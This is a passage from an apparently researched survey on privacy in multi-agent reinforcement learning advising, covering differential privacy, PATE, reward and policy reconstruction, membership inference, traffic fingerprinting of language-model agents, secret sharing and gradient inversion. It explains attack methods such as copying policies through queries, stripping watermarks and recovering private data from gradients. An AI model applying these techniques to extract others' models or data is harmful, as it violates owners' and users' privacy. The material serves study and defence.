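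To stop the total privacy loss from growing, Papernot and colleagues use the votes to train a new model, the student, on public examples. The student then answers all further questions. Its answers add no privacy loss beyond that of its training, because they are post-processing: they don't draw on the private data again. In the image task, the student was correct 98% of the time. A group of advisors could similarly vote once on each of a limited set of states and publish the resulting policy.

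*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) saves more of the privacy budget by answering only some questions. An answer uses the least budget and is most likely to be right when most voters agree, so the selection step rejects questions that divide them.

*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) found that repeated questions can still reveal the vote counts. Without noise, the collector would announce "right" every time, and the attacker would learn only the winner. Noise lets other moves win sometimes, and how often they win depends on the counts. The attacker records these frequencies and searches for the counts that best explain them. In tests with 250 voters on two image datasets, the attack recovered the counts almost exactly without exceeding the privacy budget, and it worked better when more noise was added.

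This does not break the guarantee, which covers each voter but not the overall count. The count can still be sensitive. In a separate test with census data, Wang and colleagues used disagreement among models that predict income to pick out people with PhDs, with about 75% accuracy on a balanced sample. Among advisors, a close vote might show that few know an area well. Storing the announced winner for each state would stop an attacker from repeating a question, but not from asking about very similar states.

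### Raising the attacker's cost

An advisor can also slow the attack, though without any formal guarantee. Recommending actions instead of sending Q-values usually hides a private toll, but an attacker can still copy the policy for a 100-cell grid from 100 answers.

Rate limits slow an attacker down. At one answer per minute for each advisee, copying that grid takes an hour and 40 minutes, or ten minutes for an attacker with ten identities. Following a typical route takes only six or seven answers, so a workable limit would not prevent it. The attack by Wang and colleagues used about as many queries as ordinary users of PATE make, so a strict limit would have hindered those users as well as the attack.

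A limit on repeated questions is easier to justify because an honest advisee seldom needs to ask twice unless the advisor has learned something new. It can save the answer and reuse it, as in Zhu and colleagues' Q-value sharing scheme. But an attacker can get around the limit by spreading its questions over several identities or over related states.

*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) describes a monitor that estimates how much of a model the queries have already extracted and uses that estimate to set how much of the remaining privacy budget to spend on the next answer. An advisor could similarly track how much of its grid or route an advisee has covered and adjust the budget for each answer. Any privacy guarantee would come from the fixed total budget, which the monitoring would only divide among answers.

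Gadotti and colleagues suggest extra defences for systems like Diffix, and acknowledge that these do not provide differential privacy. They also stress auditing, which for an advisor would mean logging every query so that its owner could at least find out afterwards which advisee had asked about every cell on the map.

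## Can differential privacy hide the policy or the reward itself?

An advisor may need to protect the individual experiences it learned from, such as one trip or one patient's treatment, as well as its Q-values, its policy and the reward function behind them. Differentially private training limits how much the advisor leaks about any single experience, but it does not hide the Q-values, policy or reward function, and advice is useful only if it reveals some of that information.

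Suppose an advisor at a junction has records of 1,000 trips. The left road was faster on 700 of them and the right road on 300, so left leads by 400. Changing one trip's outcome shifts the lead by at most 2, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 2 to the lead protects each trip at ε = 1. An attacker starting from even odds could be at most 73% sure how a particular trip turned out. But the noise practically never reverses a lead of 400, so the advisor recommends the left road every time and the attacker learns which road it prefers.

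The same thing happens with larger systems. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates artificial training data for reinforcement learning. It trains a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for images, on public data and then fine-tunes it on private records with differential privacy. In a set of maze tasks, agents trained on the artificial data scored 51.9 on average at ε = 1 and 69.3 at ε = 10, on a scale where a random policy normally scores 0 and an expert 100. Four other private methods scored between 2.0 and 11.7 at ε = 1. The guarantee covers individual steps in the private records but cannot also cover the layout of the maze, because an agent needs to learn something about the layout to score that highly.

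### How good can private advice be?

When the secret is the best action, differential privacy sets an exact limit on how useful the advice can be. Suppose an advisee knows nothing about a cell, so to it each of the four moves is equally likely to be the best. The advisor sends one answer under local differential privacy, which treats any two possible best moves as neighbouring inputs.

Take any possible answer, and let p be the probability that the advisor sends it when "right" is the best move. By the definition of differential privacy, the advisor must send the same answer with probability at least p · e^(−ε) when "up", "left" or "down" is the best move. After receiving the answer, the advisee can therefore be sure of "right" with a probability of at most

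p / (p + 3p · e^(−ε)) = e^ε / (e^ε + 3)

The same calculation works for every move and every answer, so the advisor can't beat the limit by sending Q-values or anything else instead of an action. Applying randomised response to the recommended action reaches the limit exactly.

The table gives the limit for one answer and the chance of getting all seven moves of a route right, using a separate answer at the same ε for each move and no other information.

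| ε per answer | One move right | All seven moves right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guessing) | 25% | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 48% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 87% | 38% |
| 5 | 98% | 87% |

An attacker copies an entry of the policy correctly with the same probability that an honest advisee picks the right move from it. To give the right move 95% of the time, the advisor needs an ε of at least 4.04, and at that level the attacker's copy is also 95% correct.

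Outside knowledge helps both the honest advisee and the attacker. An advisee that can see a wall to its left has only three moves to choose from, and an attacker with a map can rule out the same move. However, the honest advisee needs advice about fewer states than the attacker does, and it may accept a move that is nearly as good as the best. A defence can exploit these differences, but not by adding more noise to each answer.

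Private training avoids this limit because its neighbouring inputs are much closer together. In the junction example, about 200 trips would have to change before the right road matched the left, so the guarantee for one trip hardly restricts the recommendation.

### Reconstructing rewards from privately trained policies

*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether noise during training hides the reward function. The attacker knows the trained policy and where each move leads, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to search for a reward function under which the policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Of the functions that fit, the attacker picks the one with the smallest rewards.

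The tests used 24 maps based on FrozenLake, a standard task in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Half the maps were 5 by 5 cells and half were 10 by 10, and some cells carried extra rewards. Prakash and colleagues trained agents in eight ways:

- Value iteration, which calculates the value of each state directly from a known map, with noise added to every update.
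- Deep Q-learning in four versions. Three added noise to the corrections that train the neural network, and the fourth used the random functions of Wang and Hegde.
- PPO, the policy-training method mentioned in the previous section, in three versions that added noise only to the network that chooses actions.

They trained each type of agent at eight values of ε from 0.1 to 10 and once more without noise, and ran every combination ten times. They then measured how far each reconstructed reward function was from the true one. After scaling the two functions to the same size, they computed the total difference, the straight-line distance and the largest difference in any one cell. They also counted the cells where the reconstructed reward had the wrong sign.

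Prakash and colleagues found that the reconstructions did not tend to become less accurate as ε fell, which they should have if the noise protected the rewards. This held for every type of agent and on all four measures. Reconstructions from private policies were about as accurate as those from policies trained without noise. The researchers conclude that these methods offer considerably less privacy than reward functions need.

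The type of algorithm affected the accuracy of the reconstructions more than ε did. Value iteration gave the most accurate reconstructions and deep Q-learning the least accurate, although most of the agents earned similar rewards. On one map, the attacker recovered a bar of obstacles from a value-iteration policy. On another, it found a rewarding path along the edge but also mistook a dead-end corner for a rewarding cell.

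The experiment is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. For the neural networks trained with noisy corrections, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 at ε = 10, 5.4 at ε = 1 and 94,229 at ε = 0.1. The noise at ε = 0.1 should have erased nearly everything a network could learn about the rewards, yet the reconstructions were no worse than those made without noise. The most likely explanation is that the distances are a poor measure of how much a policy reveals. Prakash and colleagues compare the results for private policies with those for non-private ones, but not with those for a randomly chosen reward function, which would have shown how much the attack recovered.

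For six of the eight types of agent, the stated ε also doesn't apply to the reward function. Prakash and colleagues define neighbouring inputs as two reward functions that differ by a straight-line distance of at most 1, but the noise in these agents is scaled to the effect of a small group of training examples on the network. A different reward function can change every example at once.

The sensitivity proof for value iteration divides an inequality by a negative number without reversing it, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.05 for the whole table of state values. But one extra point of reward at the goal raises the value of nearly every cell, and on an open 5 by 5 grid the Euclidean distance between the old and new tables is about 4.8. The noise may therefore have been too small for the stated ε.

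Of the deep-learning methods, only Wang and Hegde's was designed for neighbouring reward functions. It earned much less reward than the others, and its reconstruction distances were the same at every ε. So the experiment does not show that a sound guarantee for reward functions fails, only that a low ε gives little assurance that the rewards are hidden when the guarantee covers training examples.

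### What attackers have recovered from neural networks

Several studies have attacked neural-network policies through black-box access, where the attacker sees what the policy does but not the inside of the network. A curious advisee has this kind of access. The table lists the main results, all against policies trained without differential privacy.

| Attack | What the attacker recovers | What it observes | Success |
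|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2019 | The floor plan of the training environment | The chosen action in each state | 90% of cells |
| Pan and colleagues, 2019 | The same | The probability of every action in each state | 96% of cells |
| Pan and colleagues, 2019 | Which of 5 to 9 robot or road types the policy trained on | Rewards earned in each candidate environment | 81–94% (chance: 11–20%) |
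| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | A copy of the policy | Actions over whole episodes of up to 200 steps | Same reward; nearly identical behaviour in 97% of states |
| Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021 | Whether a trajectory was in the training data | Actions along the policy's own trajectories | Over 84%; over 97% for batches of 50 (chance: 50%) |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | Whether one recorded step was in the training data | One action | AUC 0.92 and 0.97 on two models (chance: 0.5) |
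| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | Whether a whole demonstration was in the training data | One action per step | AUC 1.00 and 0.97 on the same models |

AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019) showed in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* that an attacker can copy a policy with imitation learning, which trains a new agent to reproduce recorded behaviour. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) found in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* that the copy is much better if the attacker first identifies the learning algorithm used to train the target policy. They trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms on each task, then trained a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of actions. The classifier was right 82% of the time on Cart-Pole,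 a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart.

The attacker then trains an imitator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the target's. When Chen and colleagues used the target's training algorithm, the copy eventually earned as much reward as the target, but it never did in their example with a different algorithm. They also trained an agent from scratch with the target's algorithm, and it behaved quite differently from the target. The copy had therefore learned behaviour particular to the target, which an attacker could not get by solving the task alone.

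Chen and colleagues measured the quality of their copies only on Cart-Pole, which has just two actions. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes extraction attacks on these systems as still limited. It does report a method called Stealthy Imitation for attackers who face a large state space and do not know which states to query. The method gradually steers their queries towards the states that the target normally encounters.

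*How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from an agent that had memorised its map so thoroughly that it took the same detour after the obstacles were removed. The paper's attack tries to recover such a map. The attacker knows the reward function and some general rules about how maps are built, for instance that walls are one cell thick and that every open cell is reachable. It generates random maps that obey these rules and works out the best policy for each. It keeps the maps whose policies agree most with the target's answers, combines them, makes small random changes and repeats the process.

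On 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 cells, the recovered maps had about five wrong cells each when the target revealed only its chosen actions, and about two when it revealed the probability of every action. Trying maps at random got 61% and 69% of the cells right in the two cases, so knowing the rules accounts for much of the accuracy. The smaller error is consistent with fuller advice revealing more, but the two targets also used different learning algorithms.

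Pan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a policy trained to cope with many environments would be harder to attack because it would not depend on memorising one of them. This training would not help an advisor with an ordinary Q-table, whose entries are specific to one map.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the target learned from it. Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues carried out this attack on three simulated robots in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their attacker trains its own policies on known data, then trains a classifier to recognise, from the actions alone, whether the policy that produced one trajectory was trained on another. Shuffling the steps of the training trajectories made the attack much less accurate, so the attack relies heavily on the order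 of the actions.

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked larger robot controllers that turn a camera image and a written instruction into an action. Each was trained on about 200 demonstrations per set of tasks. The attacker submits a recorded image and instruction and compares the controller's action with the recorded one. A small difference suggests the record was in the training data.

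On OpenVLA, one of the two controllers, the attacker could identify whole demonstrations without the recorded actions. The smoothness of the actions that the controller generated was enough, with an AUC of 0.999. The same method barely worked on the other controller, π0-fast, where the AUC averaged 0.61.

The leak grew as the controller improved. Before fine-tuning, the attack on single steps did no better than chance against OpenVLA. After 1,000 training steps, the attack's AUC was 0.80 and the robot completed 60% of its tasks. The AUC later settled at about 0.92 and the success rate at around 70%. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them reduced the leak, but many more tasks failed. The best compromise Peng and colleagues found was to switch off random parts of the network while it ran, which lowered the AUC to 0.72 and kept the success rate at 67%.

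None of Gomrokchi and colleagues' five defences was differentially private training, although it is designed to counter membership attacks like theirs. If the training satisfied ε = 1 for each trajectory, no membership attack starting from even odds could be right more than 73% of the time, whereas theirs was right in over 84% of cases. The same guarantee would give little protection against their attack on batches, because the privacy loss for 50 trajectories together can reach ε = 50.

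Membership inference also shows how to separate the influence of a specific record from general knowledge. *Leaky Students* (2026) presents an attack on language models trained on a teacher model's assessment of their own output. The attacker trains several reference models without the record in question, then checks whether the target assigns the resulting text a higher probability than any of them do. This comparison removes much of what any similar model would know and leaves the influence of the record. Private training is meant to limit that influence. It doesn't remove the knowledge that the models share, which is the kind of knowledge an attacker needs to recover a floor plan or copy the policy.

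### Was differential privacy ever meant to hide this?

One reply to Prakash and colleagues is that differential privacy worked as intended. It is meant to let people learn general facts from data without learning much about any individual in it. Rio and colleagues explicitly define trajectory-level privacy this way. They treat the finished policy as the training algorithm's output, which future users and attackers may inspect, and the guarantee covers only what the policy reveals about each user's trajectory.

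The reply is mathematically correct, and it suits an advisor that learns from many people. A hospital, for example, may be happy to share a good policy for insulin doses as long as nobody can trace it to a patient. The reply is less help to a delivery firm whose own vans collected all the data, because the firm's preferred route is both a general fact about those trips and the secret it wants to protect.

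The firm could ask for a guarantee that covers all its trips together. Two firms with different preferred routes would then count as neighbouring inputs, so the limit on private advice would apply.

### Making the reward function the protected input

Between these extremes, an advisor can protect small differences in its rewards, as Wang and Hegde's method does for differences of up to one point. Larger differences get a proportionally weaker guarantee. If a one-point difference has a privacy loss of ε = 1, a difference of D points has a loss of up to D.

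An attacker starting from even odds could be at most 62% sure whether a half-point toll exists, and at most 88% sure for a two-point toll. If the attacker is choosing between two possible locations for a goal worth 10 points, the limit is 99.995%, which is almost no protection. This guarantee can therefore hide minor preferences but not the goal's location.

An advisor could protect the destination by allowing differences of 10 points at ε = 1, which would take about ten times as much noise. But the best move depends on the destination, so if it could be in any of four directions, the limit on private advice applies again.

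The reward function is therefore a sensible input to protect when its private part has little effect on the best action. Tolls, fuel costs and small penalties often meet that condition, but a secret that determines the route does not.

### Deliberately ambiguous policies

When several routes are almost equally good, an agent can vary its behaviour and still perform nearly as well. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train a group of near-optimal policies together. The training rewards each policy for doing the task well and penalises the group if an observer could learn a good policy from the combined behaviour. An observer who pools many journeys sees conflicting moves in the same state and does not know which ones belong together. Zhan and colleagues report that their algorithm can find groups that meet both aims.

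*Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (2021) proposes a simpler method, in which the agent sometimes takes a worse action at random, within a limit on how much reward it may lose.

Both methods are designed to hide information from an observer who watches the agent act, and are harder to use for advice. If the advisor switches policies between answers, an honest advisee receives the same conflicting moves as the attacker. If it keeps one policy for each advisee, the attacker can copy that policy.

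An attacker can also filter out occasional bad advice by repeating the question, unless the advisor stores its random choice for each state. Neither method has a differential-privacy guarantee, so the protection depends on how the attacker learns.

Ambiguity is still useful when the secret is the advisor's own route. The advisor can recommend one good route and drive another, so the attacker gets a working policy but cannot rely on it to predict where the advisor will go.

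### Restricting access

If advice has to be accurate, the remaining option is to restrict who receives it. Access control can block unauthorised agents and limit how many questions each agent asks, but it does not stop an authorised advisee from copying the policy. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attacker can analyse or misuse such a copy offline, without the original's access controls and usage limits.

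The owner also cannot count on recognising the copy. Some owners watermark a policy by embedding an unusual sequence of actions, which they can later use to prove the policy's origin. Chen and colleagues copied watermarked policies trained with three algorithms. The copies performed as well as the originals on the normal task but did not reproduce the watermark.

The attack is also difficult to detect while it happens. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for query patterns typical of imitation learning, but note that their attacker uses only ordinary states. A method that steers its queries towards the target's normal states, as Stealthy Imitation does, would probably be even harder to distinguish from honest use.

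An advisor can also restrict access by topic. It could give exact advice about public roads but refuse all questions about the streets around its depot, so that an attacker's copy of its policy would not cover those streets. The refusals would reveal which area is sensitive, so the advisor would have to refuse questions about some unimportant areas too.

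## What can an eavesdropper learn, and what stops it?

Access rules decide who may ask for advice, but others can listen in on a wireless link. An eavesdropper cannot choose the questions, but honest agents may ask most of the ones it would have chosen. In the protocol of da Silva and colleagues, an agent asks about a cell roughly 12 times in its first 100 visits. With nine such advisees on a grid, an eavesdropper could hear one advisor answer more than 100 requests about the same cell. If each answer carried fresh noise, the eavesdropper could average out the noise without sending a message. Its estimate would be rougher than a curious advisee's, because the answers arrive over hours or months of training, while the Q-values are changing.

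A listener can also combine what different agents send. *LCGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for language-model agents that exchange internal representations instead of text, distinguishes an observer of one link from an observer of the entire stream. It warns that traces too weak to use in one message can become much easier to recover when messages are combined. In advising, every advisor within reach can answer a single broadcast request, so one listener can copy several policies at once.

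### What a request gives away

Each request includes the advisee's current state, so an eavesdropper can reconstruct an agent's route from the requests it makes on its first trip through unfamiliar cells. Requests become rarer as the agent gains experience. After 100 visits to each cell, it makes at least one request on only about one in nine trips along a seven-cell route.

Adding noise to the advisor's answers doesn't protect the advisee, because its requests still reveal its exact state. Decoy requests help less than they might seem to, since the true requests have to form a connected path and most decoys don't fit it. A better remedy is for the advisee to download the whole Q-table instead of asking about single states. If the advisor freezes a privately learned table, as described earlier, the advisee can download all 400 values for a 100-cell grid and look up its own position without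 revealing it.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting the link hides requests and answers from outsiders but not from their recipients. When an agent broadcasts its request, every agent within reach, including an attacker that joined only to listen, learns the sender's location.

Outsiders can still see who sends messages, when they send them, and how long the messages are. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds only a small constant to each message's length. If an advisor sent its recommendation as a word, a listener could recognise "up" by its two letters and "right" by its five. A one-byte code for each action would fix this. It is harder to hide which advisors reply. An advisor refuses by staying silent, so outsiders too can tell which advisors know the area.

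The size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal what someone is asking a language model. Language models send their answers in small pieces, and McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers on the encrypted pieces from 28 models to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal from thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could catch 5–20% of these conversations without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. Padding the messages at random, sending several pieces together and injecting fake packets each reduced the leak, but none removed it.

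Agents that use tools leave a more distinctive traffic pattern, because actions such as web searches and image downloads each have their own timing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, identified which of 50 language-model agents a user was talking to with 86.7% accuracy. They then guessed each person's occupation, from 12 groups, based on the mix of agents that person used. The right group was among their top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. Three random guesses would succeed about 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. The same leak can also be used for oversight, and *ANT* (2026) offers 276,417 recorded traffic flows for organisations that want to monitor agents without reading their messages.

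These results do not carry over directly to small advisors, whose answers are a few numbers sent all at once. These advisors can also protect themselves more easily, by sending messages of equal length at fixed times, even when they have no answer to send. This uses more bandwidth and shortens battery life.

### Computing together without showing the inputs

Secure multi-party computation lets several agents calculate a result from their private inputs without showing them to one another. One method, additive secret sharing, splits each input into random-looking pieces. Suppose agents A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 9 and want only their sum. Each agent picks three numbers whose sum, keeping only the last two digits, equals its value. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two agents.

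| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (value 3) | 40 | 85 | 78 |
| From B (value 5) | 61 | 17 | 27 |
| From C (value 9) | 14 | 52 | 43 |
| Total, last two digits | 15 | 54 | 48 |

Each agent adds up the pieces it holds and broadcasts the total. The totals add up to 117, whose last two digits give the right sum, 17. Any two of A's pieces are consistent with every possible value of A.

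Secret sharing does not replace encryption, however. An eavesdropper on all the links hears A receive 61 and 14 and broadcast 15, so A must have kept 40. The eavesdropper also hears A send 85 and 78, and can then recover A's value, because 40 + 85 + 78 = 203, which is 3 modulo 100.

The result of the computation can also reveal private values. If A and B share their values, 3 and 5, they can subtract them from the total of 17 and learn that C holds 9. *Secure Multi-party Computation for Cloud-based Control* (2019) says the method hides everything except the result, and *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014) notes that an exact result may reveal a party's data to someone with enough outside knowledge. As a remedy, the 2014 paper requires each party to meet its own differential-privacy guarantee, which holds even if the adversary knows the other parties' data and has seen every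 message.

How many colluding agents a protocol can withstand depends on whether it assumes that attackers have limited computing power. According to *TPMDP* (2023), protocols that rely on this assumption can tolerate collusion among all parties but one, while those that don't generally need an honest majority. Even within these limits, the protocols don't restrict what colluders can deduce from the result.

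*The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* points out that programs often loop through each user's events, so a calculation's running time and pattern of storage access can also leak information about encrypted data.

For advising, multi-party computation would be most useful for hiding the request. It would take the advisee's state and the advisor's Q-table as private inputs and return the recommended action. The advisor would not learn where the advisee is, but the advisee would still get the action and could copy the policy one state at a time. The advisor could also no longer notice that someone is asking about every cell on the map.

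### Three layers of protection in StarCraft

*Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2023) combines secret sharing with two other protections. The method, PE-VDN, modifies an algorithm in which a central computer collects every agent's experience and trains one neural network per agent. The team's Q-value is the sum of the agents' Q-values.

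The first change removes the central computer. To correct its own network, an agent needs only one fact about its teammates, the error in the team's prediction:

r + Σ mᵢ, where mᵢ = γ · max Qᵢ(next state) − Qᵢ(current state and action)

Each agent can calculate its own mᵢ without sharing its experience. But mᵢ is the negative of the difference that recovers rewards from a Q-table, so broadcasting it could reveal what each agent contributes to the team's reward. PE-VDN therefore uses secret sharing to compute the sum of these values. Each agent also trains its network with DP-SGD, a form of the private training described earlier. An episode's privacy loss stops growing once the episode leaves the store of experience used for training.

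Gohari and colleagues tested this in a StarCraft battle between three agents and three computer-controlled enemies. Removing the central computer and adding secret sharing had little effect on the win rate. With DP-SGD, the agents kept 80% of the original algorithm's win rate at ε = 2.90 and δ = 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. Training was unstable, so they saved the best networks and penalised later ones for moving too far from them.

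The ε of 2.90 covers what the trained networks and their actions reveal about past experience, but not the sums that the agents exchange during training, which contain no noise. Two colluding agents can subtract their own values from these sums to get the third agent's exact mᵢ for every example in the batch. If the agents added noise to mᵢ before sharing it, the guarantee could cover the sums as well, but the agents would probably lose more battles.

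### Learning to communicate through noise

Adding noise to messages before sending them protects against both eavesdroppers and recipients. In *Privacy-preserved Fully Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Social Systems*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues prefer this to homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, because they consider such encryption too demanding for devices such as rescue robots. Their agents add Laplace noise to the Q-values they send to neighbours, and the noise shrinks over time so that learning can converge.

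Total privacy loss can stay finite even if the noise added to messages shrinks over time. *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* (2026) proves this for agents that solve an optimisation problem together, and its guarantee covers every message an agent ever sends. The proof requires the effect of a change in the private data to fade faster than the noise. For example, if the first message adds ε = 0.1 to the privacy loss and each later one adds 90% as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 1. A change in a private reward function does not meet this condition, because it permanently changes the settled Q-values. As the noise shrinks, each new message therefore reveals more about the reward function.

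DPMAC, by Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *DPMAC*, keeps the noise constant and trains the agents to cope with it. Its agents do not give advice. They send each other lists of numbers whose meaning they develop during training. At each step, an agent does the following:

1. It combines the messages from the previous step and uses the result, together with its own observation, to choose an action.
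2. A neural network turns the observation and the action into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the agent draws a message from that distribution.
3. The agent adds Gaussian noise, with a variance calculated from ε, and sends the message to its teammates.

The agents train with the noise present, and the corrections pass from the receiving network back to the sending one. A sender can therefore learn to reduce its own randomness when the privacy noise is large, and a receiver can learn how much weight to give the messages it receives. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the receiver's role with agents that report a private bit by randomised response. At ε = 1, each report has a 27% chance of being false. If eight of ten agents hold a 1, an average of 6.4 will report a 1, but a receiver can use the error rate to correct this average to 8.

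The guarantee covers all the messages one agent sends in one step. Neighbouring inputs differ in one element of the agent's data, here one step of experience. Covering a whole episode of T steps at the same ε requires T times the variance, so 25 steps require five times the standard deviation. The published algorithm adds only enough noise to cover a single step, so the ε values in the experiments do not cover a whole route.

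The noise may be too small even for single steps. The proof assumes that each message depends on a random sample of the agent's past steps, which reduces the noise needed, but the printed algorithm computes the message from the current observation and action. Without the sampling, the same formulas require noise with a standard deviation nearly nine times the maximum length of the whole message at ε = 1, and about 86 times at ε = 0.1.

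In three simulated tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared DPMAC with two other communication methods under the same noise and with agents that did not communicate. At ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁴, the other two methods did worse than the agents that did not communicate. DPMAC lost only a little reward and in most cases matched or beat those agents. At ε = 0.01, it still did well in two tasks but clearly worse in the third, a chase between predators and prey.

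DPMAC's rewards at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 were very close, although the noise differed by about a factor of ten. This may be because the agents learned to manage mostly without messages. That would still be an improvement on the other methods, whose agents kept acting on messages that the noise had ruined.

### Policies that depend less on messages

In *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*, Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) explicitly aim for independence from messages. A trusted planner calculates every agent's policy in advance. The agents then share their locations at every step, while each tries to hide its route from teammates and eavesdroppers. One example is two rideshare drivers who coordinate without revealing their true locations.

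Each agent reports a location that it could have reached from the last one it reported. If the true location qualifies, the agent reports it with probability

1 / ((n − 1) · e^(−ε/k) + 1)

where n is the number of reachable locations and k is the number of steps in which neighbouring routes may differ. Otherwise it picks one of the reachable locations at random. With five reachable cells, ε = 1 and k = 3, the agent reports the truth 26% of the time, compared with 20% by pure chance. The guarantee covers the complete sequence of reports, but only for routes that differ in at most three steps. Two routes that differ in twelve steps have a privacy loss of up to 4.

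In the main test, two agents had to pass each other through two narrow corridors without colliding. Policies designed only for success reached their goal 99% of the time with truthful reports and 13% of the time with private ones. Chen, Hawkins and colleagues then had the planner give up a little success to reduce "total correlation", a measure of how much the agents' behaviour depends on one another, which is zero when every agent acts independently. The new policies succeeded 92% of the time with private reports, and changing ε made little difference. In a second test, where four servers had to coordinate their repairs, the new policies succeeded more than 87% of the time even at the strongest privacy setting.

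These teams succeed because they hardly need to know where their members are. An advisee that still needs advice cannot do the same, since asking about a false location brings advice about the wrong cell, so it can only ask less often. The planner is also a weak point, because it has information on how every agent moves and what the team is trying to do.

### What a server can see in gradients

Agents that train a shared network often send gradients, the corrections to the network, to a central server. Encryption protects the gradients in transit, but the server decrypts them. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* describes TRACE, an attack on robots' gradients. The attack assumes that the server follows the rules but tries to learn private information from what it receives, and that it knows the network and has practice data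 from similar robots.

An eavesdropper can easily recover the actions from the gradient of the network's last layer, which has one column per action. If an action turned out better than expected, the entries in its column add up to a negative number, and those in each other column add up to a positive number. If it turned out worse, the signs are reversed. The paper proves that this identifies the action exactly under mild conditions, but not when the policy never varies.

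TRACE recovers the camera images with a neural network trained on gradients from the practice data. Successive views of a room overlap, so the network uses earlier gradients and its own earlier reconstructions to work out the next image. In simulated homes left out of training, using eight consecutive gradients instead of one reduced the squared error in the reconstructed images by about three quarters.

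The table shows how often TRACE identified the robot's action out of five possibilities, for two training algorithms.

| Defence | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Pruning: send only 10% of the gradient | 99.9% | 89.0% |
| Round each number to 8 bits | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Round each number to 4 bits | 37.9% | 50.2% |
| Add strong Gaussian noise | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 21.4% | 27.4% |
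| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 17.6% | 24.5% |

With pruning or mild rounding, the images also remained about as clear as before. DP-SGD brought the attack's success rate close to the 20% expected by chance, but this result may overstate the protection. The attacker had trained only on clean gradients, so it may have failed because the defended ones were unfamiliar. The similar results at ε = 10 and ε = 1 fit that explanation. An attacker trained on defended gradients could do better. The experiment did not measure how well robots trained with these defences would navigate.

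Secure aggregation, a form of multi-party computation, would show the server only the sum of many agents' gradients. This method adds heavy cryptography, and TRACE does not cover that setting. Without a server, agents must instead protect their gradients from each other. In *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026), a teacher agent adds noise to each gradient it shares directly, and its total privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of gradients it shares.

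The table sets the main defences against four kinds of observer.

| Observer | Encrypted links | Multi-party computation | Noise added before sending | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on a link | Hides content, but not timing, length or who is talking | Hides inputs, unless the eavesdropper reads every unencrypted piece | Limits what each message reveals, but protects the asker only if the request is noisy too | Protects single experiences, but not requests |
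| Curious advisee | No protection | Hides the rest of the table, but not the answer | Limits the leak per answer, and the losses add up | Protects single experiences, but not the policy |
| Central server | No protection | Shows the server only the combined result | Limits the leak per gradient, and the losses add up | Protects against the server only if agents add the noise themselves |
| Colluding agents | No protection for messages they receive | Lets all agents but one deduce the last agent's input to a sum | Still works, but the losses from all their answers add up | Protects single experiences, but not exact values shared during training |

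## What does the noise cost, and does it let false advice through?

Adding noise to an advisor's answers makes them less useful to honest advisees. It also makes false advice harder to recognise, because an odd answer may be noisy rather than deliberately false. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from the BRNES experiments and the follow-up by Hossain and La.

### How fast BRNES learned

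Hossain and colleagues compared BRNES, at ε = 1, with the protocol of da Silva and colleagues, which sends exact recommended actions, and the differential advising of Ye and colleagues. They ran the comparison on three grids. The small grid was 5 by 5 cells, with 5 agents and 1 obstacle. The medium grid was 10 by 10, with 10 agents and 3 obstacles, and the large grid was 30 by 30, with 20 agents and 5 obstacles. In some runs, a share of the agents were false advisors.

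The table gives the average learning time, in seconds, before the agents reached the goal.

| Grid | False advisors | Da Silva and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 91 | 700 | 552 |
| Small | 20% | 3,125 | 777 | 585 |
| Small | 40% | 4,170 | 970 | 754 |
| Medium | 0% | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
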